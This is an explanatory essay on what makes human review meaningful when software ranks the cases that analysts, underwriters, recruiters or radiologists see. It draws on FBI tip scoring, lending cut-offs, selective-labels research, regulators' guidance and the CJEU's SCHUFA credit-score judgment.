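# Meaningful human review when a machine ranks what analysts see

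## How a ranking decides which cases a person sees

Organisations combine machine ranking with human review when they have more cases than their staff can read. Software scores and sorts the cases, and people then decide the ones that reach them or confirm the software's assessment. Lenders do this with loan applications, employers with job applications, hospitals with scans, and police and intelligence agencies with tips and seized messages. Here, "reviewer" means anyone who does this work, such as an underwriter, hiring manager, radiologist or analyst.

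Laws and internal policies often require that a person take a real part in such decisions. UK data protection law calls this "meaningful human involvement". The ranking determines which cases a reviewer sees, and the reviewer cannot correct errors in the rest. Most discussion of meaningful human involvement concerns a later stage, when the reviewer has a case on the screen with a machine's suggestion beside it and can disagree.

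### From arrival to cut-off

The FBI's ranking of public tips is a fairly well documented example. The FBI's tip line receives four or five thousand calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Keys on AI Enhanced Capabilities for Law Enforcement*. A model called Complaint Lead Value Probability scores each one using the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip. The Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of AI uses describes the score as the probability that a tip has "lead value", meaning for instance that it deserves referral to a partner agency or contains a threat to life. Software then sorts the queue by score, highest first.

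Staff then work down the list as far as their numbers allow. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, writes in *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents* that the data from a single search warrant can hold 180,000 messages, enough to occupy six or seven analysts, working seven days a week, for four or five weeks. That is about 700 to 1,100 messages per analyst per day. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the bureau had more than 75 such batches. Patel has also said of tips sent to the bureau's tip line that with humans alone "we would never sift through them all" (*Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

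The cut-off is the score or position below which no reviewer sees a case. Some organisations set it by rule. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns job applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a score below a set threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter can look. In other organisations, the cut-off falls wherever reviewers run out of time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) studies the teams that watch company networks for intrusions, and defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches any decision. Analysts also create informal cut-offs when they face a steady stream of false alarms: the paper lists writing blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity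 and relying on the tool's own severity score.

Many systems then train the model on the reviewers' decisions. The FBI's model learned from the past decisions of the people who reviewed complaints. In network security, *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' earlier actions to close harmless alerts by itself.

### Order, depth, hiding and substitution

A ranking can do four different things to a case, and "the AI only prioritises" may describe any of them.

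The mildest way a ranking can affect what a person sees is by changing the order of the cases. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. Four weeks later they reported the same films in an order set by software, which had graded each film from normal to critical and also drafted the reports. The average time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical films, and from 826 to 88 for normal ones. Most of that drop cannot come from the ordering, because the drafting sped up all the reports. The effect of the ordering shows in the time critical films took relative to normal ones, which fell from 86% to 47%. Changing a case's position in the list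 seems to matter much more than flagging it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only sent a notification cut it by 7.6%.

A score can also affect how closely a person reads a case. In the Singapore study, the median time spent on a film graded normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds; for critical films, it fell from three minutes to just under two. A radiologist opened every film in both rounds, so a log of opened cases would look the same. The study measured reading time but not diagnostic accuracy, so it doesn't show whether 12 seconds is enough for a normal chest film. Banks also use scores to adjust the depth of review, by routing applications to senior or junior underwriters.

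A ranking can also keep cases from reaching a person at all. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, describes a "gray zone" strategy in which an automated system approves the high scores and rejects the low ones, and underwriters get only the borderline applications in between. Most large retail credit operations work this way, according to the handbook. At Upstart, an online lending marketplace, 91% of the loans made in the second quarter of 2026 required no human involvement by the company (Upstart, 2026). That figure covers only completed loans, so it doesn't show how the company handled applicants who didn't get one.

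The FBI hides cases from reviewers too, at least in one channel. Its model also screens social media posts directed at the bureau, and only posts above a threshold go forward for review. Yet an FBI official has said that "we continue to have a human assess every tip". Both statements can be true if posts below the threshold never count as tips, in which case the official's claim doesn't cover them.

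The fourth effect is substitution, where the reviewer reads a machine's summary instead of the case. FBI software now transcribes calls to the tip line and drafts a summary of the threat. The public documents do not establish whether the scoring model works from that draft. If it does, a detail omitted from the summary could both lower the tip's position and be missing from what the examiner reads. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) provides better figures on summaries, from a tool that condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Staff using the tool spent 23 fewer minutes per case on transcripts. Specialists had checked every summary beforehand and withdrew 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so anyone who doubted a line had to search the transcript for it.

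The tool went into operation in April 2026. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister responsible said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. Under that rule, the summary is supposed to be only an aid. But the 23 minutes came out of time spent on transcripts, so the summary replaced some reading, or at least some rereading.

### The error a reviewer sees and the error nobody sees

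A ranking that hides cases below a cut-off can show a case that does not matter (a false positive) or hide one that does (a false negative). The reviewer opens a false positive, finds nothing and closes it, which wastes a few minutes and leaves a record. If this happens all day, the staff complain and somebody adjusts the model. Nobody opens a false negative, so it produces no override (a reviewer's decision against the machine's recommendation).

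An internal FBI email from September 2019, obtained by FedScoop for *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, shows the second kind of error before the new workflow went live. In it, an IT specialist pointed to two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this once this goes live". The specialist could identify the two tips presumably because people had already assessed them under the old process, so their verdicts could be compared with the scores. Once the new workflow replaces the old one, the agency can make that comparison only if people deliberately keep reading some low-scored tips.

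In lending, a bank can turn away far more borrowers who would have kept up their payments than it approves who fall behind. The OCC's handbook has a teaching example with 2,500 imaginary borrowers in a grid of scores, which shows the share in each cell who fell behind. A bank that tolerates a delinquency rate of about 6% sets its cut-off at 200 on its own scorecard and approves 1,500 of them. The cells add up to 86 borrowers who fall behind among those 1,500, and the bank finds out about every one. Of the 1,000 below the cut-off, 114 would have fallen behind and 886 would not. A real bank using that cut-off would never find out that those 886 would have kept up their payments. It may still be right to refuse the whole group, since one bad loan can cost more than several good ones earn, but the bank can't learn from its own refusals whether its estimate of the group was too harsh.

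De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss this problem as "selective labels": past decisions conceal the true outcome for some cases, which leaves a gap in the data used to train a model. Retraining can make the gap worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an extreme example, which can be described as a loan problem. Suppose the applicants never change, all of them would repay, and nine in ten have a trait that the model counts against them. The lender accepts only the other tenth, all of whom repay, and retrains the model on their records. The retrained model puts the largest weight it can on the trait. If the lender had seen everyone's outcome, the weight would have gone to zero and everyone would have got a loan. Their proposed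 remedy keeps the rejected applicants in the training data and assumes the worst about them within stated limits, so it works well only if the lender knows something about the people it turned away.

Some products build in a cruder protection. Relativity sells software for legal document review that continually rebuilds its model from lawyers' decisions on each document. According to Relativity's *Running Prioritized Review*, by default 140 of every 200 documents served to reviewers are the highest-ranked ones left, 40 have middling scores, and 20 are picked at random. An administrator can switch off the middling and random groups. Reviewers then get through the top-ranked documents faster, and the model concentrates on topics they have already marked as relevant.

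A ranking can also produce many false negatives at once. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) tested three ways of choosing which security alerts to escalate, using 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled. The test portion contained only 503 distinct patterns of features, so the study mostly ranked clusters of similar alerts. When cases are that similar, one mistakenly low score can keep analysts from seeing any of the cluster.

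### One hundred thousand items

Suppose 100,000 items arrive, 200 of them matter, and reviewers have time for 1,000. The ranking is good but imperfect, and it puts 150 of the 200 that matter among the 1,000 that reviewers open.

| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Unshown | 50 | 98,950 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The cut-off here is position 1,000. At the pace implied by Patel's figures, one analyst could review the items shown in about a day but would need between three and five months to review the full pile.

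Prevalence is the share of cases that are of the kind sought, here 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. It can be lower in real queues. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements at one large security operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, which would be 10 of the 100,000 cases here.

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of all the cases that matter which the whole process finds. If 200 cases matter and the model places 150 of them above the cut-off, reviewers who never make a mistake will find all 150. Recall is then 75%, and more training or care at the review stage can't raise it further. Reviewers who catch 80% of the 150 will find 120, and recall falls to 60% (0.75 × 0.80). A better ranking can therefore raise recall more than better reviewers can. If the model had placed 190 of the 200 above the cut-off, reviewers who catch 80% would have found 152,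 slightly more than perfect reviewers find with the original ranking.

The elusion rate is the share of unshown cases that should have been shown. Here it is 50 in 99,000, or about 0.05%, but those 50 cases are a quarter of everything the organisation was looking for. An agency that reports only the elusion rate will therefore look much better than one that reports recall on the same data. The model also seems to work well to reviewers, because about one in seven of the cases they open matters, compared with one in 500 overall. It does work in that it raises the share of relevant cases in the queue, but reviewers still don't see the 50 it missed.

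With reviewers at 80%, the process misses 80 cases. Reviewers saw 30 of these, which raises the question of whether the review was real: whether they had the time, information and authority to disagree with the score, and whether they used them or simply followed it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. That test can be applied to the 1,000 items reviewers were shown. The other 50 missed cases fell below the cut-off, so no reviewer saw them. They raise the question of who is accountable, including who chose the cut-off, on what evidence, and whether anyone ever looks below it.

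A reviewer can assess the highly ranked cases carefully and still rubber-stamp the rest. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on the regulator's work with employers, describes a hiring manager who concentrates on the candidates a tool has marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, despite being trained to review every score. The ICO says human involvement must extend "to every candidate, not just those who score highly", unless the employer treats the decisions as automated and applies the legal safeguards for those. An employer with 300 applicants could comply by reading every application. But if an agency has 100,000 items and time to read only 1,000, any assurance it can give about the other 99,000 has to come from something other than a person reading each one.

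## Four views of what makes human review meaningful

People disagree about what an agency with 100,000 items and time to read 1,000 must do before it can call its process human review. Some hold that a competent person must assess every case before the decision takes effect. Others think that nobody can read everything, so review is meaningful when people sample cases from the whole system, including those the machine didn't show analysts, and test the reviewers. Sceptics think people are bad at catching a machine's errors, and that rules requiring them to try mostly protect the machine and whoever bought it. A fourth group cares more about results than about who looked, and thinks compulsory human review can make the results worse.

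Few people hold only one of these views. The ICO, for example, has drafted a strict definition of human involvement, but the law it enforces lets organisations do without human involvement in many cases. The EDPS recommends sampling but also thinks a check made before a decision takes effect matters most.

### A person assesses every case

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the legal restriction on fully automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. In 1995, an EU directive turned this into a more general right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

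The word "solely" in Article 22 could have let an organisation escape the rule by paying somebody to click "approve". In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and not token, so a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score does not take the decision outside the article. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, which binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains.

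The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March, breaks the same idea into five criteria ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The person involved should:

1. assess the decision at a point when doing so can actually affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
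5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A junior clerk who spots a mistake but has no power to correct it fails the third, and a senior manager who has full authority but sees only a score fails the fifth.

The ICO says reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. It therefore rejects ad hoc spot-checks, which leave some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. This is true however good the checks are. If an organisation checked a random tenth of its decisions and found no errors, it would know a good deal about its system, but nine in ten of the people affected would still have had no person involved in their decision.

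The person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone's case arises, and neither does typing in the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the result only if the customer challenges it. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement. It says there is meaningful involvement when an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The employer should also keep a record of how the manager took part.

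In the clocking-in example, the software chooses which employees the manager considers, and the ICO raises no objection. Employees it doesn't flag get no warning, so being left out of the manager's review doesn't harm them. In hiring, a high score brings a benefit, so an applicant the software doesn't show the recruiter may miss out on a job. When a tip to the FBI is ranked low, the person harmed may be a future victim who appears nowhere in the file. A duty to assess every affected case is therefore easiest to apply where the only people affected are those the machine picks out.

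The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber may best illustrate why the check should come first. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection regulators, lists Article 22 and the duty to inform people about the use of their data as the legal basis. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. Uber said it would appeal. A year-end audit might have shown Uber how many suspensions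 were mistaken, but by then a wrongly suspended driver would have gone months without income from Uber.

Another argument for human review is based on justice and doesn't depend on error rates. Green (2022) sets it out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, although he thinks human oversight rules are the wrong remedy. An algorithm follows decision rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to a novel or marginal case. Officials such as judges and social workers get much of their legitimacy from their ability to adapt to such cases. Green cites the philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns, who holds that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. On this argument, a person with unusual circumstances is owed the attention of someone who can recognise those circumstances as unusual, even if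 the machine is right more often.

UK law no longer goes this far. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). The five criteria therefore determine whether a decision counts as human or automated, and an organisation that fails them owes the person the safeguards.

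The criteria are also still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the UK culture department's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, expected the final guidance later in the year and a statutory code of practice after that. No final text seems to have appeared by early December.

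### Sampling the system and testing the reviewers

The EDPS observes that the volume of automated decisions in welfare, policing and healthcare triage often makes it impractical for a person to check each one in real time. Reviewers can instead examine a representative sample for errors and unfair treatment.

A supporter of sampling can add that a rule requiring a person to see every case does little to control what that person does with it. In one example the EDPS gives, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could come from attentive officers using a good system or from officers deferring to a poor one, and someone has to test the officers to find out which.

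In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland's employment service, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An organisation could describe both schemes as having a human in the loop, and a log of completed reviews would have supported that description.

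The EDPS therefore proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is deciding by itself and design its oversight accordingly. Outside auditors would check how far staff depend on the machine and consider whether staff should record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as some radiologists do. For critical decisions, a second person would check the first person's decision. The two can review in sequence, which suits work with time for reflection, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. Parallel review takes more of the second person's time but prevents the first opinion from swaying the second. Managers would also test attention during ordinary work. In X-ray screening, for instance, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn whether they caught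 them.

These proposals draw on institutionalised distrust, an idea the EDPS takes from the scholar Johann Laux. Democracies build in elections, courts and publicity in case officials are incompetent or ill-intentioned. Laux wants the people who oversee algorithms to work under similar constraints. Organisations would justify each system in writing, rotate its supervisors and involve more than one person in supervisory decisions. They would also publish the results of tests on how well their human oversight performs, and people harmed by a system could go to court. Laux concedes that these measures wouldn't guarantee a risk-free system.

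The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, turns this approach into a self-assessment for EU institutions. It treats the quality of oversight as something managers can measure, using regular figures such as how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system. Under the checklist, reviewers periodically decide cases without the machine's help, have a maximum workload for each shift, and can halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault. The checklist also covers audits of sampled decision logs. The EDPS warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet" and can't substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the institution should keep it out of production until it is fixed.

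The EDPS writes about sampling a system's outputs and does not specifically discuss cases that a ranking leaves unread, but the reasoning extends to them because a low score is also an output with consequences. In the example of 100,000 items, a sample drawn only from the 1,000 that reviewers opened could not contain any of the 50 missed items below the cut-off. Planted test cases wouldn't find those items either, because they test the reviewers. Someone would have to read a sample of the 99,000 unopened items. The checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for logs, which here would mean reading 10,000 items, ten times what the reviewers have time for. An agency with this much material would have to choose a much lower rate or hire more people.

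The EDPS acknowledges that sampling has drawbacks. Reviewers usually look at a sampled decision after it has taken effect, so the harm may already have happened. People outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works less well for a group they belong to. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, covering different groups, using the findings to improve the system and the training, and publishing the method. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Supporters' strongest reply is probably that people outside the sample were never going to get a full review. An agency that can read only 1% of its material can use all of that time to review what the machine selects, or use some of it to check what the machine rejects.

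### Oversight as false reassurance

Ben Green, who works on technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They included 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about contested US risk assessments in criminal justice and child protection. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition in certain circumstances if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

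Green argues that such rules have two flaws, and that the first causes the second. First, most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, if they can't, promising oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial tools while doing little to protect people from them. Officials and the public are reassured that a person is in charge, so they don't ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Green calls this a regulatory loophole. He also notes that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that when they do discuss the evidence, they usually express doubts about it.

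The argument applies even to promises that organisations keep. The FBI says that a human assesses every tip. By Green's reasoning, people who hear this may stop asking how good the scores are, or whether an examiner would notice a bad one. Time pressure makes the second question more serious. Speaking about decisions to ban Gmail accounts, Green said that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

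Green would let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but he would shift the burden of proof to the agency before use begins. An agency would first write a justification for using the algorithm in a high-stakes decision. It should reject any tool that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, even if a person would review the output. The agency would also have to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could start using the tool only after the document had passed public review and been approved.

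The natural way to test a ranking before launch would be to run the new scores alongside the old process for a while, with people still reading everything, and count the important cases that the cut-off would have hidden. The FBI specialist who warned about two tips seems to have made a similar comparison. Under Green's proposal, that warning would have belonged in a public document that someone had to approve, not in an internal email. The public stage is difficult for secret programmes, but an agency could still complete the first stage and show the results to a court or a legislative committee.

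Green also objects that oversight rules let agencies and vendors push responsibility onto junior staff. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

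One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were keeping the core cool. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, and the regulators who let maintenance standards slip.

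Elish finds a similar mismatch in aviation: "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, yet a decades-old US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

Elish uses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to explain why some operators escape blame. A software error caused the machine to give six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians saw a message indicating that no dose had gone out, so they could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. In Elish's account, moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and around operators who could see that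 something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it.

These conditions suggest who would get the blame for a failed ranking. If an attack followed one of the 30 important items that reviewers saw but missed in the running example, investigators could identify within minutes the person who closed it. They would need longer to identify whoever decided to fund only enough staff to review 1,000 items, or whoever trained the model. The reviewers never saw the 50 important items below the cut-off, so for those items they are in much the same position as the Therac-25 technicians. They could lose that defence if their agency had told the public that a person checks everything.

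### Judging by results

Elish says in a footnote that she isn't arguing against automation, and that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer overall. People who judge oversight by results would put that fact first. For them, how much of the flying a person did matters less if passengers survive more often.

Their argument is strong where attention is scarce, because an agency that can't review everything has to select items somehow. Reading in order of arrival uses no algorithm and treats every item alike, but if the agency in the example read the first 1,000 items this way, it should expect to find about two of the 200 that matter. With the ranking, 150 of them reach a reviewer. Reading everything would work better than either, but it would require a hundred times the staff or a long delay, and some threats to life are too urgent for a delay.

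The view has supporters in several fields, though most defend only part of it. Green cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues from 2015 and 2018 as evidence that algorithms make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. Consistency also matters morally. Discretion lets officials notice unusual circumstances, but it also means that two people with the same facts can get different answers from different officials. Green also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq for the position that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

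Another part of the case is that adding a person can do harm. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, warn that in a badly combined system "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed, human bias undermines algorithmic consistency". Some of Elish's own cases support this. The journalist Mike Gray said the Three Mile Island plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. Elish cites this as an example of unfair blame, and perhaps it is. But someone concerned with preventing meltdowns can consider the operators blameless and still conclude that giving poorly informed people the power to override the pumps was dangerous.

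The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a clearer example. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car, including automatic braking, were off while the car drove itself. Elish reports that the car would probably have stopped in time with those features on. Uber had in effect relied on a safety driver's attention instead of a working machine safeguard, and the driver was looking down until just before the impact.

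In the running example, someone with this view would compare the results with and without compulsory review. If the agency acted on all 1,000 top-ranked items without review, it would act on 150 of the 200 that matter. Reviewers who catch 80% of those would reduce that to 120, but they would also dismiss most of the 850 items that don't matter. If acting on an item only means forwarding a tip to a local police force, losing 30 real cases may be worse than sending several hundred useless tips. If it means suspending someone's livelihood, 850 false alarms would be intolerable, and avoiding most of them is well worth losing the 30 real cases. So this view supports human review where there is evidence that people improve the outcome.

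Lenders already work roughly this way when they send underwriters only borderline applications. That is a commercial choice and doesn't prove that borrowers get better results. Medicine can produce stronger evidence, because a patient's later diagnosis often reveals what a scan reader missed and because hospitals can run randomised trials, as Swedish researchers did with AI-supported mammography.

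The UK's 2025 Act may be the closest legislation comes to this view. It lets a machine decide first in many cases and gives people a right to challenge the decision afterwards. Human reviewers can then focus on people who think the machine got their case wrong and who may have facts it lacked. This depends on people knowing that a decision has gone against them. A rejected borrower usually knows, but someone who sent in a tip cannot tell that it ranked 40,000th.

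### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what review is for. If it is meant to reduce errors, researchers can measure whether it does, and the answer may differ between chest X-rays and threat reports. Accuracy figures answer only part of the question if review is meant to give each affected person a decision-maker who can listen and change course. A study showing that reviewers add nothing to accuracy would count against the view that they should assess every case, but it would not refute the claim that people are owed an accountable human. That claim is strongest in lending, hiring and benefits, where the decision is about an identifiable person. It gives less guidance when an agency searches 100,000 messages for a threat to somebody else.

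The views also differ on how reassuring a good average is. Samples and outcome figures describe a system as a whole, and a system can perform well overall while failing one group badly. The EDPS therefore wants samples that cover different groups, and anyone who favors judging by results would need outcome figures broken down by group.

| | Assess every case | Sample and test | Distrust oversight rules | Judge by results |
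|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must examine | Each case in which the decision affects someone | Samples of shown and unshown cases, and the reviewers' own performance | The case for using the system at all, and proof that its oversight works | Outcomes, and individual cases where a human look improves them |
| When | Before the decision takes effect | Throughout, often after the decision | Before deployment | As outcomes become known, or when someone challenges a decision |
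| The 99,000 unshown items | Read them, or admit that the machine decided and provide safeguards | Read a random sample | Justify the cut-off publicly before using it | Leave them if the ranking finds more than any affordable alternative |
| Who should answer for a miss | A reviewer with real authority, and the organisation | The organisation, through audits and the courts | The agency and vendor that chose the system | Whoever set the cut-off and tracks the outcomes |
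| Evidence that would move its holders | Reviewers with time and authority still rarely correct the machine, or full review causes harmful delay | Affordable samples are too small to detect rare misses, or reviewers do well only on tests | Reviewers reliably catch serious errors in real work, and agencies fix or withdraw systems as a result | Outcome figures omit the unshown cases, or good averages hide serious failures for some groups |

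## Whether a credit score or ranking is already the decision

Those who want a person to assess every case before the decision takes effect assume that everyone can tell when the decision happens. When a bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score, the decision might be the refusal, which an employee may have approved, or the score itself. Under EU law, which of these counts as the decision affects which company has to explain the outcome and whether the borrower can ask for a person to review it.

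### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about someone, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect because it changes what the person is entitled to. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

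Even then, an organisation may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. People also have a right to know that a decision is automated and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

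So lenders have a good deal of room to automate, but the duties are heavy enough that most organisations would rather avoid them. The easiest way to do that is to say that the software only advises and a person decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, instead said that a different company made the decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA estimates how likely a consumer is to, for instance, repay a loan. It puts the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

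SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded this information as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

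In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision, finding that all three conditions were met. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the court found the word broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The processing was automated because software produced the score by profiling OQ. To assess the effect on her, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score that plays such a determining role affects the applicant significantly.

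The court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The lender might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information. OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and refused to treat the score as merely preparatory.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions to produce them. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided one, because it regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden judges. The CJEU also confirmed the data protection authorities' view that Article 22 is a prohibition.

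The test is less precise than it looks, because the CJEU set no percentage and its judgment contains no figures on how many low-scoring applicants got loans anyway. The phrase "draws strongly" came from the question the Wiesbaden court asked, and "almost all cases" came from that court's findings of fact. The finding also concerned only low scores. A bank could have underwriters carefully consider every high-scoring application and still meet the test if it refuses nearly everyone else. The "gray zone" strategy in the OCC's handbook would clearly meet it, since the system rejects low scores and underwriters see only the borderline ones.

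### When nobody reads the application

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 60, and the other 240 people get a rejection email. Everyone ranked below 60th is rejected, so the ranking has more influence over the outcome than SCHUFA's score did.

We hardly need the SCHUFA judgment to conclude that Article 22 covers the employer. SCHUFA could at least point to a lender that acted on its score. In the hiring example, the same organisation ranks the applicants and rejects them, and no person later makes a decision about any of the 240. The employer could reply that a person decided to stop at 60, but that decision was about the recruiter's workload and was made without considering any particular applicant.

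The judgment matters more when a separate company does the ranking. A vendor that ranks applicants on an employer's instructions usually counts as the employer's "processor" under the GDPR, and the employer keeps the main duties. A company that builds its own profiles of candidates and sells the scores to many employers looks much more like SCHUFA.

The reasoning is weaker where the ranking changes only the order. If the recruiter eventually reads all 300 applications with equal care, a low position means a delay of a few days, which probably isn't a significant effect. The delay becomes significant if the employer fills the post before the recruiter gets to the bottom of the list. A delay could also matter in a benefits office, where a person at the back of the queue may go without money for weeks. If the recruiter has seen the scores and spends only a few seconds on each of the last applications,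 a court would have to decide whether that counts as reading them.

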